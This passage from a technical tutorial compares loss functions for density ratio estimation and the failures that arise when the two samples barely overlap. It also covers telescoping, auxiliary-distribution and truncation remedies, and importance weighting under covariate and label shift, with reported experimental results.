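| Exponential | 1/(2ρ^(3/2)) | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| KLIEP | 1/ρ | 0.39 | 39 |
| LSIF | 1 | 0.50 | 5,000 |

Square loss here is the squared difference between a score and its label, which is +1 or −1. The Itakura–Saito divergence comes from audio analysis and amounts to KLIEP with P and Q swapped. Multiplying a loss by a positive constant doesn't change where its minimum is, so the values in the table can be compared only within a row.

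A falling weight means that an error of a given absolute size matters less at large ratios. Under logistic loss, the penalty for estimating 1 when the ratio is 2 is 0.17, but the penalty for estimating 199 when it is 200 is about 0.00001. Under LSIF, both penalties are 0.5. The penalty for estimating half the true ratio is the same at every ratio under Itakura–Saito. Under logistic loss, it levels off near 0.31 as the ratio grows. Under LSIF, it grows with the square of the ratio, so a few inputs with large ratios can dominate the fit.

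These weights assume that the samples from P and Q are the same size, or that their examples are weighted so that both samples count equally. Menon and Ong show that when the sizes differ, the divergence depends on π, the share of examples that come from P. For logistic loss, the same derivation gives a weight proportional to 1/(ρ(1 + kρ)), where k = π/(1 − π). With one example from P for every nine from Q, k is 1/9, and the weight stays close to KLIEP's 1/ρ for ratios well below nine. A larger share of Q examples therefore puts relatively more weight on large ratios. This is why the misspecified linear fit in the unequal-variance example came closer to the true ratio at x = 3 when Q supplied more of the examples.

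To test whether the weights predict where an estimate is accurate, Menon and Ong built a problem that a linear model cannot solve. Inputs are uniform on a square, and η is the input's angle from the horizontal axis, divided by 90 degrees. They trained three linear models, each with a step-shaped weight that is 100 times larger within a narrow band of probabilities than outside it. The bands correspond to ratios within 0.2 of 0.5, 1 and 2, and the last band covers probabilities from 0.643 to 0.688. They trained each model on 50,000 examples per side and measured its error at each threshold on 10,000 new examples from Q. Each model's error dipped sharply around the ratio emphasized by its weight. So when a rule only compares the ratio with a known cut-off, the choice of loss can concentrate a limited model's accuracy near that cut-off.

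The choice of loss can matter even when the classifier's scores are used only to rank examples. KLIEP and LSIF emphasise probabilities near one, so Menon and Ong expected LSIF to do well at the top of a ranking. They compared it with logistic loss on eight data sets with ordinary binary labels. On the magic data set, LSIF placed 0.95% of the positives above the highest-ranked negative, compared with 0.18% for logistic loss. Logistic loss was better over the whole list, ranking a random positive above a random negative 84.2% of the time, compared with 83.3% for LSIF. The same pattern held on average over the eight data sets. Another loss, designed for the top of the list, did about as well as LSIF there and better over the full ranking.

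### Starting from the error measure

Menon and Ong start from a loss and derive its error measure. Zellinger goes the other way. Choose a strictly convex function φ, which fixes the error measure B_φ, and an increasing function g that turns a score v into an estimate r̂ = g(v). Up to an added constant for each label, only one strictly proper composite loss has an excess equal to half the average of B_φ(r, r̂) over Q. Written in terms of the estimate, it is

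- −φ′(r̂) for an example from P
- r̂ · φ′(r̂) − φ(r̂) for an example from Q.

At an input with ratio r, the Q loss plus r times the P loss equals B_φ(r, r̂) − φ(r). Since φ(r) does not depend on the estimate r̂, minimizing this sum over r̂ also minimizes B_φ(r, r̂). Zellinger proves that no other form of loss has this property. Setting φ(ρ) = ½ρ² gives LSIF, and setting φ(ρ) = ρ log ρ − ρ gives KLIEP.

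The function g does not affect the error measure, but it determines whether the loss is convex in the score, which makes training a linear or kernel model much easier. Writing h for the inverse of g, Zellinger shows that the loss is convex exactly when

−1/ρ ≤ φ‴(ρ)/φ″(ρ) − h″(ρ)/h′(ρ) ≤ 0 for every ratio ρ.

Choosing h = φ′ makes the middle expression zero, so a convex version always exists.

Zellinger uses the recipe to build losses whose weight rises with the ratio, because none of the standard losses do this. The main example has the weight e^(2ρ). If the score were the ratio itself, the middle expression would be 2 and the loss would not be convex. Choosing h = φ′ instead gives the estimate r̂ = ½ log(2v), with a loss of −v on P examples and ½v(log(2v) − 1) on Q examples.

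In one illustration, Zellinger assumes unlimited data and restricts the estimate to the form kx² + d, which cannot match the true ratio. The exponential weight fits the largest ratios better than logistic loss or LSIF does. A regression weighted with its estimates has a squared error below 0.040 under P, compared with more than 0.067 for logistic loss, but a slightly higher error under Q, at 0.798 against 0.778. The exponential weight also does a little better on average in domain-adaptation benchmarks.

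Zellinger fitted kernel models to 10 and 100 observations in total. With 10 observations and little regularisation, the LSIF estimates exploded. The exponential-weight estimates did not, but they had the drawback of being flatter than LSIF's, which Zellinger attributes to the heavier penalty on errors at large ratios. The link function also flattens them, because multiplying the score by ten raises the estimated ratio by only 1.15.

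The exponential weight is also extremely sensitive to the range of the ratio. Estimating 1 when the ratio is 2 gives a loss of 8.1, but estimating 9 when it is 10 gives a loss of about 72 million, roughly nine million times as much. Existing theory on error rates does not cover this loss, and Zellinger leaves open how much data it needs.

### Density ratios by ordinary regression

Hines and Miles show how to use these losses in standard regression software. Their method, Bregman–Riesz regression, gives each observation one weight for how much it represents P and another for how much it represents Q. The regression outcome is the P weight divided by the sum of the two, and the regression weight is half the sum. Any program that fits a weighted regression with a suitable loss can then estimate η, and the odds η/(1 − η) are the density ratio. They provide code for R's generalised linear models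 and a Python package for boosted trees, neural networks and kernel methods.

With two separate samples, this is ordinary classification, because every outcome is one or zero. The more general form is useful when the samples share members, which often happens in causal inference. Suppose 40 of 100 patients received a treatment, and researchers want to estimate the average outcome if everyone had received it. They need to reweight the treated patients, Q, to resemble all the patients, P. A treated patient belongs to both groups, with a P weight of 1 and a Q weight of 100/40 = 2.5. That patient's regression outcome is 1/(1 + 2.5), about 0.29, with a regression weight of 1.75. An untreated patient belongs only to P and has a regression outcome of 1, with a regression weight of 0.5.

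Hines and Miles compared four losses on simulated data of this kind, with 2,000 patients, 20 covariates and a true average outcome of 1. The next table gives the median absolute error in that average over 100 data sets, relative to the answer with the true ratios.

| Loss | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares (as in LSIF) | 0.244 | 0.078 |
| Kullback–Leibler (as in KLIEP) | 0.188 | 0.045 |
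| Logistic | 0.121 | 0.039 |
| Itakura–Saito | 0.076 | 0.034 |

Of the four losses, least squares also had the highest root-mean-square error in the ratio for both models, although it is designed to minimise that error. Hines and Miles suggest that it overfits the large ratios. Optimisation may also be part of the cause, because both models predict the log of the ratio, and by Zellinger's condition least squares is the only one of the four losses that is not convex in the log-ratio. When nearly all the true ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2, the choice of loss made no clear difference.

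Hines and Miles advise using logistic or Itakura–Saito loss when overfitting to large ratios is a concern, while Zellinger argues for emphasising those ratios. Their experiments differ in what limits the estimate. Zellinger's illustration has unlimited data and a model whose form cannot match the true ratio, so weighting large ratios more heavily moves the unavoidable error away from them. Hines and Miles have flexible models and few examples with large ratios, so the same weighting makes the fit depend more on those few examples.

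### The balancing loss for trees

Awaya and colleagues designed their balancing loss for sums of small decision trees. For a positive function w, the loss is the average of 1/w over P plus the average of w over Q. At any input, p/w + qw is at least 2√(pq), with equality when w = √(p/q), so the best w is the square root of the density ratio. Multiplying P by 1/w and Q by w then gives them equal mass in every region, hence the name. The lowest possible loss is 2∫√(pq), so training also estimates the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions, 1 − ∫√(pq).

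The loss matches exponential loss with balanced classes, so it has the weight 1/(2ρ^(3/2)). The method adds a rule for growing trees, which chooses each new tree's splits to best separate the two reweighted samples in Hellinger distance. An ordinary classification tree would instead use a criterion meant for predicting labels. If a leaf holds 30% of the reweighted P sample and 10% of the reweighted Q sample, the optimal update triples the estimated ratio there. Training applies only a small fraction of that update, to avoid overfitting.

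In three 20-dimensional tests with 5,000 examples per side, gradient boosting with the balancing loss had a mean squared error in the log ratio of 0.049, 0.057 and 0.128. AdaBoost's odds had errors of 0.061, 0.070 and 0.137. KLIEP and a version of LSIF had much larger errors, from 0.55 to 3.4, but they used kernel models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. Measuring error on the log scale also penalises LSIF heavily for estimates near zero. Another advantage of the balancing loss is that it resembles a likelihood, which allowed Awaya and colleagues to compute Bayesian intervals for the ratio at each input. The intervals were too narrow in one of the 20-dimensional tests.

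### Matching the loss to the use

Logistic loss is a sensible default. It is convex in the log-odds, always gives positive ratios and limits the influence of a few extreme inputs. It also suits ranking all the inputs, whereas LSIF is worth trying when only the top of the list matters. A rule with a fixed, known cut-off can use a step weight around it, but the classifier must then be retrained if the cut-off changes. For boosted trees, the balancing loss is a good option, particularly when one sample is much larger than the other. The guarantees for learned deferral rules require a strongly proper loss, meaning one whose excess grows at least as fast as the squared error in the probability. Logistic loss is strongly proper.

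The loss is hardest to choose for reweighting. Hines and Miles note that the error in a weighted average is at most the root-mean-square error of the ratio times the root-mean-square outcome, so squared error in the ratio, the measure behind LSIF, is a reasonable target. But in their simulations, training on it directly can give a worse squared error than training on logistic loss. Logistic loss or Itakura–Saito is safer when examples are few or some ratios are very large. LSIF and Zellinger's rising weights are more promising when data are plentiful, the model is too simple to fit the ratio everywhere, and the ratios stay within a modest range.

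The loss used to choose between candidates can differ from the losses used to train them. The LSIF objective on held-out data, ½r̂² averaged over Q minus r̂ averaged over P, estimates half the squared error up to a constant that is the same for every candidate. It can therefore be used to compare a logistic fit with a KLIEP fit, although a few large values of r̂ can make the comparison noisy.

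## Checking the estimate, and repairing it when the samples barely overlap

Held-out loss can show which of several estimates is best, but not whether that estimate is accurate. The risk of relying on a bad estimate is greatest when the two samples barely overlap, because a classifier can then tell them apart almost perfectly and still get the density ratio badly wrong.

### Why near-perfect classification is bad news

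Let P be N(6, 1) and Q be N(0, 1), with 1,000 examples of each. The true log ratio is

log r(x) = x²/2 − (x − 6)²/2 = 6x − 18,

which is zero at the midpoint, x = 3. Only 0.135% of each distribution lies beyond the midpoint, so about one example per side crosses it. A classifier that assigns everything above 3 to P is right 99.87% of the time.

Any rising line that crosses zero at x = 3 assigns the same labels, so its accuracy is the same. Doubling the slope from 6 to 12 squares the estimated ratio at every input, which turns 66 million into 4 quadrillion at x = 6. Yet the expected logistic loss rises only from 0.0038 to 0.0052. Almost all the information about the slope comes from the few examples near the midpoint, and the standard large-sample formula gives the slope estimate a standard error of about 1.6. At x = 6, the estimated ratio would be near 540,000 if the slope were one standard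 error too low and near 8 billion if it were one too high.

In about one in six data sets, every P example lies above every Q example. A steeper line then always fits better, so logistic regression has no finite solution. The software stops at a large slope that depends mostly on its iteration limit or its penalty on large coefficients.

Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021), in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, analyse the same kind of case with means at m and −m and show that the number of examples needed to avoid this outcome grows exponentially in m². One P example in 740 falls on the wrong side of the midpoint when the means are six apart, one in 32,000 when they are eight apart, and one in 3.5 million when they are ten apart.

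Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. In their experiments, a single classifier usually worked when the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q was below about 20 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The divergence in the example above is 18 nats. The threshold is only a rough guide, because one of their failures has a divergence of about 13 nats, with P and Q normal distributions centred on zero with standard deviations of 0.000001 and 1. A one-parameter classifier of the right form was still very inaccurate after 10,000 examples, and multiplying the sample size by a constant factor reduced the error by only a constant amount.

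The ordering can still be correct. With one input variable, every positive slope ranks the points correctly, but with many variables the ranking may be wrong, because many different planes can separate two distant clouds of points and each plane ranks the points differently.

### How the failures show

Separation is one of five common failures, and they leave different traces.

| Failure | Typical sign | What can hide it |
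|---|---|---|
| Separation | Accuracy near 100%, and scores that keep growing as training continues | A low held-out loss |
| Unbounded ratio | A few Q examples carry most of the total weight | A Q sample with no examples where the ratio is large |
| Overfitting | Much larger ratios on P's training examples than on new P examples | Checking on the training data |
| Miscalibration | Predicted probabilities that differ from held-out frequencies | Too few examples with extreme predictions |
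| Wrong model class | Errors within subgroups, and estimates that change when new terms enter the model | Stable results from more data |

An unbounded ratio does not require separation. The earlier pair N(1, 1) and N(0, 1) has one, although the two distributions overlap well.

Overfitting can also occur when the true ratio is small everywhere. Kato and Teshima call this train-loss hacking in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*. A flexible network gives huge outputs on P's training examples, as in the earlier LSIF example. The outputs also grow under logistic loss, even though that loss cannot fall below zero. Capping the network's output during training does not help, because the network then tends to output the cap on every P example.

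### Three checks and what they miss

We can check calibration by sorting held-out examples into bins by their estimated ratio. In each bin, the share of P's examples that landed there, divided by the share of Q's, should match the average estimate for the bin's Q examples. If 200 of 1,000 P examples and 50 of 1,000 Q examples land in a bin, the estimates for those 50 Q examples should average about 4.

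This check is weakest at large ratios. Since r averages one under Q, at most a fraction 1/t of Q can have a ratio of t or more. A held-out sample of 1,000 Q examples contains, on average, at most one with a true ratio above 1,000, so the check cannot distinguish a ratio of 1,000 from one of a million. As Zellinger notes, the usual losses favour accuracy at small ratios, so errors tend to be concentrated at large ones. A bin's average can also be right when some of its estimates are too high and others too low, which is how a constant prediction passes the check. Binning by another variable, such as age, may expose such errors.

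The estimated ratio should also average one over held-out Q examples. Kato and Teshima use this check to monitor training. It detects a missing sampling correction and some overfitting, but a constant estimate of one passes, as does any estimate rescaled to average one.

A correct estimate can also fail this check. In the example with means six apart, the true ratio averages one under Q only because of extremely rare inputs near 6. Its average over 1,000 examples from Q is below 0.1 more than nine times in ten. An average this far below one may mean that the samples overlap too little for the ratio to be useful as a weight, even if the estimate is right.

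A stricter check compares other averages. If φ(x) is a patient's age, the average of r̂(x)φ(x) over Q should equal the average age under P. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) builds these conditions into training as hard constraints. The constrained averages are then weak evidence of a good fit, so a check needs quantities that the training did not use, such as the spread of ages, which can be wrong even when the average age matches.

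The third check is to refit the classifier on resampled data, or from new random starting values, and compare the log ratios at the inputs that matter. In the example, estimates of the log ratio at x = 6 would have a standard error of about 4.9, large enough to reveal the problem. But with a strong penalty on the slope, every refit would give a similar slope that is too small. In *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023) used a single classifier to estimate a Kullback–Leibler divergence whose true value was 100 nats, in 40 dimensions. Over three runs the estimate was 29.03, with a spread of 0.09.

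### Telescoping through intermediate distributions

Telescoping replaces one easy classification problem with several harder ones. Rhodes and colleagues use these steps for continuous data.

1. Pair each P example x_P with a random Q example x_Q.
2. For a series of values of a between 0 and 1, mix each pair into a new example, √(1 − a²) · x_P + a · x_Q. Each value of a gives one intermediate data set.
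3. Train a classifier to distinguish each data set from the next.
4. Convert each classifier's output to a log ratio and add the log ratios up.

In the running example, suitable values of a give intermediate distributions N(5, 1), N(4, 1) and so on down to N(1, 1). The log ratio of N(k + 1, 1) to N(k, 1) is x − k − 1/2, and the six log ratios add up to 6x − 18. Each classifier has plenty of examples near the midpoint between its two means. If the six fits were independent, the standard error of the log ratio at x = 6 would be about 0.5 instead of 4.9. The fits share data, so this figure is only approximate.

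For the two normal distributions centred on zero, telescoping with 100 examples was more accurate than a single classifier with 100,000. Rhodes and colleagues also used both methods to model images of handwritten digits, by estimating the ratio of the images' density to that of a simpler reference distribution. With a Gaussian reference, encoding the images took about 1.4 bits per pixel with telescoping and about 2.0 with a single ratio. With a neural reference model that already fitted the digits well, both methods took about 1.1. So telescoping helped mainly when the gap between the two distributions was large.

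This method requires training several classifiers and searching over the number and spacing of the intermediate distributions. The classifiers are also applied to examples unlike those they were trained on. The classifier for N(1, 1) and N(0, 1) is trained on almost no examples near 6, but its estimate there still enters the sum. This is harmless in the example because the log ratio is a straight line. Rhodes and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and suggest that sharing parameters between the classifiers helps. Srivastava and colleagues tested the effect of the mismatch on two narrow, distant Gaussians with three intermediate distributions. All four classifiers were accurate on their own training distributions, but both they and the combined estimate were inaccurate on examples from P and Q.

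Later work makes the path continuous. If p_t moves smoothly from Q at t = 0 to P at t = 1, then

log r(x) = ∫ ∂/∂t log p_t(x) dt, from t = 0 to t = 1.

With p_t = N(6t, 1), the integrand is 6(x − 6t), which integrates to 6x − 18. One network can learn the integrand for every t. *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) describes DRE-∞, the 2022 method that introduced this approach, and warns that adding more steps to ordinary telescoping requires more computation and may still leave gaps that are too wide. The continuous version normally needs a numerical solver to evaluate the integral at each input. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) trains a network that avoids the solver. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) also aims to combine the accuracy of path methods with the speed of direct ones.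 Path methods have therefore largely replaced plain telescoping in research on distant distributions.

### Estimating the ratio in a learned feature space

Choi and colleagues transform the data before classifying it. They train a normalising flow on the two samples combined. The flow is an invertible neural network that maps data to a standard normal distribution. They then pass both samples through the flow and train the classifier on the results. An invertible map rescales p and q by the same factor at each point, so their ratio does not change.

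In one experiment they used ratios to steer an image generator towards a chosen set of digits. Ratios from the feature space produced 6.7% more images of the right kind than ratios from the original pixels, and 16.4% more in a harder test with inverted colours. In another, they weighted synthetic training images for a character classifier. The classifier's accuracy was 78.4% with weights from the feature space, 76.5% with weights from the pixels and 75.6% without synthetic images. The method requires training a flow, which may be harder than the original problem.

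The method's invertible map can't change how well the best possible classifier separates P from Q, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. With a single input, an invertible continuous map keeps or reverses the order of the examples, so separated samples stay separated. The map can only give the ratio a shape that is easier for the classifier to learn. Srivastava and colleagues make the same objection, and the method performed poorly in their tests on distant distributions.

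### Adding auxiliary distributions

Srivastava and colleagues add one or more auxiliary distributions that overlap both P and Q. They train one multi-class classifier on all the samples and get the ratio from it using the conversion for several distributions given earlier. Because the classifier is trained on examples from the whole region, the method avoids telescoping's mismatch between training and use. They tested it by estimating Kullback–Leibler divergences, which are averages of log r(x) over P. The next table gives the results in nats.

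| Problem | True value | Single classifier | Telescoping | Feature space | Auxiliary distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension | 200 | 22 | 136 | 15 | 203 |
| 40 dimensions | 100 | 29 | 34 | 14 | 120 |
| 160 dimensions | 136 | 25 | 69 | 14 | 134 |
| 320 dimensions | 240 | 25 | 100 | 11 | 217 |

The auxiliary method was the most accurate in every row, though its estimate was 20% too high in one. It needed one auxiliary distribution in the first row and at most five in the others, while telescoping used up to 28 and 15.

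The results depend partly on the classifier's scores being quadratic functions of the inputs, which is the right form for Gaussians. Auxiliary examples near 6 can show that Q is rare there, but if the Q sample has no examples in that region, the estimate of how rare depends entirely on the quadratic form. In the three tests that replaced both Gaussians with heavier-tailed Student-t distributions, the errors were about 4% to 10%, so a moderate mismatch did little harm to these averages. Errors at individual inputs could be larger. Srivastava and colleagues give no error bounds, and they say the choice of auxiliary distribution matters a great deal.

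The two papers, which share three authors, also report different results for telescoping on the same image benchmark. Rhodes and colleagues report more than 97% accuracy for a character classifier built on features learned by telescoping. Srivastava and colleagues got at most 91% from telescoping with four characters per image and 85% with nine. They got close to 100% from their own method.

### Stopping a flexible network from overfitting

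Kato and Teshima change the loss so that huge outputs on P examples no longer pay. Suppose the ratio never exceeds some maximum, and choose a constant C below one divided by that maximum. The LSIF loss can then be written as

½(E_Q[r̂²] − C · E_P[r̂²]) + E_P[½C · r̂² − r̂].

With exact expectations, the first term cannot be negative, because Cp(x) is at most q(x) everywhere. In a finite sample, overfitting can make it negative. The correction replaces any negative value with zero. In the earlier LSIF example, the network outputs 1,000 on every P example and zero on every Q example. With C = 1/3, the correction raises its loss from −1,000 to about 165,700.

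Kato and Teshima tested the correction by training networks to rank images from one class above images from other classes. For cars, the chance of ranking a random car above a random other image rose from 76% to 96%. With 1,000 examples each from two 100-dimensional Gaussians whose means were one apart, the correction cut the mean squared error of the estimated ratio from 4.8 to 1.6 at the best setting of C. But an estimate of one everywhere has an error of e − 1, about 1.7, when averaged over Q, so most of the gain came from removing wild estimates, and the network learned little about the ratio itself.

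The correction needs a rough upper bound on the ratio, and it cannot supply information that the samples lack. On the 40-dimensional problem in the table, Srivastava and colleagues estimated 1.6 nats with the best corrected model, when the true value was 100.

### Truncated and relative ratios

Truncation replaces every estimate above a limit D with D. It is applied after training, so unlike a cap on the network's output, it doesn't affect what the network learns. It removes little of the total weight when the samples overlap well. For N(1, 1) and N(0, 1), truncating the true ratio at 10 lowers its average under Q from 1 to 0.99. For N(6, 1) and N(0, 1), the same limit lowers the average to 0.008, so the truncated weights represent less than 1% of P.

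A smoother option is the relative ratio, which compares P with a mixture of P and Q:

r_α(x) = p(x)/(αp(x) + (1 − α)q(x)) = r(x)/(αr(x) + 1 − α).

For α between 0 and 1, the relative ratio r_α(x) never exceeds 1/α, even where q is zero. One can estimate it directly by drawing a share α of the class −1 examples from P and the rest from Q, then training as before. Every classifier already provides one relative ratio. If a share π of the pool comes from P, then r_π(x) = η(x)/π, with no division by a small number. When the samples are equal in size, r_½(x) is twice the predicted probability.

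The relative ratio rises whenever r rises, so it orders inputs exactly as r does. A rule that ranks inputs, or sets its threshold on held-out scores, therefore works equally well with either ratio. Using the relative ratio does change a weighted average, however. In the hospital example with α = 0.1, the ratios 0.2, 1 and 3 become about 0.22, 1 and 2.5, so patients aged 65 and over make up 55% of the reweighted records instead of 60%. A larger α makes the weights more stable but moves them further from the target.

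Uehara, Sato and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Nets from a Density Ratio Estimation Perspective*, used the relative ratio to train an image generator, whose early outputs barely overlap with real images. With a Kullback–Leibler loss, learning stopped between the 20,000th and 37,000th epochs when they used the ordinary ratio, but continued when they used the relative ratio with α = 0.2. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) proved an error rate for neural estimates of the relative ratio. The proof assumes that the estimate is bounded, which the network's final layer can guarantee.

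### Theory for unbounded ratios

Bounded relative ratios also offer a way to estimate unbounded ordinary ones. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, estimate r_α with a kernel method, truncate the estimate slightly below 1/α and convert it back with

r = (1 − α)r_α/(1 − αr_α).

When α is one half, this is the usual conversion from a probability to odds. The truncation keeps the denominator away from zero, and the limit rises with the sample size n.

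How fast the error falls depends on the tail of the ratio. If the average of r^m under Q is finite, the root-mean-square error in the ratio shrinks at least as fast as n to the power −(1 − 4/m) · ι/(2ι + 1), where ι measures the smoothness of r_α. With ι = 1, halving this bound takes about eight times as much data if the average is finite for every m, and 64 times as much if it is finite only up to m = 8. If it is finite only up to m = 4, the bound does not shrink with more data.

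Other recent results use different assumptions. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) covers neural networks, including one trained by logistic regression, when large ratios become exponentially rare under Q. Even the mild pair N(1, 1) and N(0, 1) violates that condition because its ratio is lognormal, which has a heavier tail, though the pair does satisfy the condition on r^m for every m. Liu and colleagues note that theory for classifier-based estimates of unbounded ratios usually assumes a specific form for the ratio, such as an exponential model.

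These results do not solve the separation problem. For N(6, 1) and N(0, 1), the average of r^m under Q is finite, at e^(18m(m − 1)), but the error bound includes its square root, which is e^180 for m = 5. The bound would be useless at any realistic sample size, even if the theorem did not require a bounded input space. Liu and colleagues also list bias from the smoothing, the truncation and the final conversion as an unsolved problem.

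### When another method is better

If the only goal is to weight the existing Q examples, it may be better to choose the weights directly than to estimate the ratio as a function. Kernel mean matching gives each example a weight so that the weighted Q sample matches the P sample on a large set of averages defined by a kernel. The user sets a maximum weight in advance, so no single example can dominate.

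In *KMM-CP*, Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) use these weights for conformal prediction of molecular properties. They argue that a classifier gives extreme weights when overlap is poor, which reduces the effective sample size, while kernel mean matching controls the mismatch and the size of the weights together. Their method cut the gap between promised and actual coverage by more than half compared with existing methods. A selective version also discards P examples that Q cannot represent, while keeping at least a minimum share, and its guarantee covers only the examples it keeps. The disadvantages are that the user has to choose a kernel and a maximum weight, and that the method gives no ratio for new inputs.

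No set of weights can help when Q has no examples where P has most of its probability, as in the case with means six apart. The remaining options are to collect more data or to assume a shape for the distributions. When there are only a few inputs and the assumed shape is credible, fitting the two densities separately can be more accurate than a classifier, despite the usual advice against it. If both distributions are known to be normal with variance 1, their sample means give the log ratio at x = 6 with a standard error of about 0.2, compared with 4.9 for logistic regression. Estimating the variances as well raises the first figure to about 0.8. This accuracy depends on Q being normal even six standard deviations from its mean, and a sample of 1,000 is too small to check that.

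## Reweighting data when training and deployment inputs differ

Density ratios let labelled data from one population stand in for data from another when the samples from the two overlap enough. Let Q be the source distribution, which supplies labelled examples, and P the target distribution, where the model will run and only inputs are available. Under covariate shift, the input distributions differ, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same.

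### The importance-weighting identity

Write Pr(y | x) for the label probabilities that source and target share. The expected loss of a model h on the target is

E_P[ℓ(Y, h(X))] = ∫ p(x) · Σ_y Pr(y | x) · ℓ(y, h(x)) dx.

Replacing p(x) with q(x)r(x) turns this into an average over the source:

E_P[ℓ(Y, h(X))] = E_Q[r(X) · ℓ(Y, h(X))].

The ratio r(x) is then called an importance weight. In the hospital example, suppose the model misdiagnoses 5% of patients under 40, 10% of those aged 40 to 64 and 20% of those aged 65 and over. Its error rate at the training hospital is 9.5%. Weighting the same records by 0.2, 1 and 3 respectively gives 15.5%, the error rate to expect at the new hospital.

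The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs.
2. Train a probabilistic classifier to tell target inputs from source inputs, ignoring the diagnoses or other task labels.
3. Convert its output at each labelled source example into an estimated ratio.
4. To evaluate an existing model, average its loss on those examples with the ratios as weights. To refit the model, minimise the weighted loss.

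As in the earlier example, the squares of the three weights would give the wrong error rate, 18.4%, even when divided by their sum.

### When the label probabilities change too

Suppose the disease looks different in the new hospital's older patients, and the model misdiagnoses 30% of them instead of 20%. The true error rate is then 21.5%, but the weighted estimate is still 15.5%. We cannot detect this problem from unlabelled inputs. The correct weight is p(x, y)/q(x, y), which equals r(x) times p(y | x)/q(y | x). Estimating that second factor requires either target labels or another assumption.

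One such assumption is label shift, also called target shift, in which the proportions of the labels change but the distribution of inputs given each label does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a disease that may be more common in one place than another while its symptoms stay the same. The correct weight is p(y)/q(y), which depends only on the label. If 10% of patients at the training hospital have the disease and 30% at the new one do, each sick patient gets a weight of 3 and each healthy patient a weight of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

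The ratio of the input densities is not one in this case either. Liu and Guo (2026), in *Learning under Target Shift*, write it as an average of the label weights:

r(x) = Σ_y (p(y)/q(y)) · Pr_Q(y | x).

If a patient's symptoms imply a 50% chance of disease at the training hospital, the input ratio is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.78, or about 1.89. Even if a classifier that compares the two hospitals' inputs estimated this ratio perfectly, the weights would be wrong, because sick and healthy patients with these symptoms would both get 1.89 instead of 3 and 0.78. The chance of disease in the weighted data would stay at 50%, but at the new hospital it is 79%.

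Lipton and colleagues estimate the label weights without target labels. Suppose a diagnostic model flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones at the training hospital, and flags 31% of all patients at a new one. If a fraction u of the new hospital's patients are sick, then 0.8u + 0.1(1 − u) = 0.31, so u = 0.3. The method works even if the model is biased or badly calibrated, as long as the model's confusion matrix (the table of predicted against true labels) is invertible. With two labels, the model must flag sick and healthy patients at different rates. When the outcome is continuous, estimating the label weight is a harder problem, because the weight becomes a function that solves an integral equation. Liu and Guo give a kernel method for this case, with an explicit error rate.

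### How much weighting helped in experiments

Menon and Ong tested the covariate-shift procedure on two tasks. In the synthetic task, the outcome is −x − x³ plus noise, source inputs follow N(0.5, 0.25), and target inputs follow N(0, 0.09). They fitted a weighted regression to 200 labelled source examples and used 200 target inputs to estimate the ratios. They divided the squared error by the variance of the outcomes, so a model that always predicts the average outcome has an error of 1.

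The other task was to predict whether Amazon reviews of electronics were positive, using 3,000 labelled book reviews. The measure for this task is pairwise disagreement, the chance that the model ranks a random negative review above a random positive one. Both columns show averages over 25 random draws of the data, and lower values are better.

| Loss used to estimate the ratio | Synthetic task | Amazon reviews |
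|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1.272 | 0.158 |
| Exponential | 0.674 | 0.202 |
| Square | 0.676 | 0.131 |
| Logistic | 0.689 | 0.132 |
| KLIEP | 0.692 | 0.150 |
| LSIF | 0.774 | 0.150 |

With logistic weights, the error on the synthetic task fell from 1.27 to 0.69, so the model went from doing worse than guessing the average to doing better. On the reviews, pairwise disagreement fell from 0.158 to 0.132, with standard errors of only about 0.002.

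Exponential loss had the lowest error on the synthetic task, though the margin was well within the noise. On the reviews, it did much worse than no weighting. Menon and Ong used the same regularisation strength for every loss, which may have been a poor choice for exponential loss on the reviews, where each input had 100 features. A practitioner without target labels might not notice this failure, because a validation error computed with the same bad weights would also be wrong.

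Zellinger ran a larger benchmark on the related problem of choosing settings for methods that adapt neural networks to a new domain when the target has no labels. One can use importance weights either to pick the network with the lowest weighted error on source data or to fit a weighted combination of all the networks. Zellinger trained 9,174 networks using 11 adaptation methods on 22 problems. With the two ways of using the weights, this made 484 parameter-selection tasks. The next table gives the average accuracy.

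| Data and use of the weights | Exponential | LSIF | Logistic | Zellinger's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, pick one | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.773 | 0.776 |
| Amazon reviews, combine | 0.766 | 0.781 | 0.774 | 0.789 |
| Motion sensors, pick one | 0.745 | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| Motion sensors, combine | 0.709 | 0.717 | 0.713 | 0.722 |
| Images, pick one | 0.513 | 0.514 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
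| Images, combine | 0.519 | 0.521 | 0.521 | 0.522 |

Zellinger's loss, whose weight rises exponentially, was among the best in 56% of the comparisons, compared with 23% for LSIF, 17% for exponential loss and 13% for logistic loss. But most of the gaps were small. Its largest lead over the next-best loss was 0.008, and the difference was 0.002 or less in four of the six rows. The standard deviations over three random initialisations were mostly between 0.01 and 0.05.

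How the weights were used made a bigger difference. On the motion-sensor data, using them to pick one network gave an accuracy of about 0.745 regardless of the loss, while using them to combine networks gave at most 0.722, which is lower than the 0.732 from training on source data without adaptation.

### The cost in effective sample size

Weighting removes bias but adds variance, because a few heavily weighted examples can dominate an average. The effective sample size measures this cost. It is the number of examples from the target itself that would give an equally precise average. For weights w₁ to w_n, the usual estimate is

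n_eff = (w₁ + … + w_n)²/(w₁² + … + w_n²).

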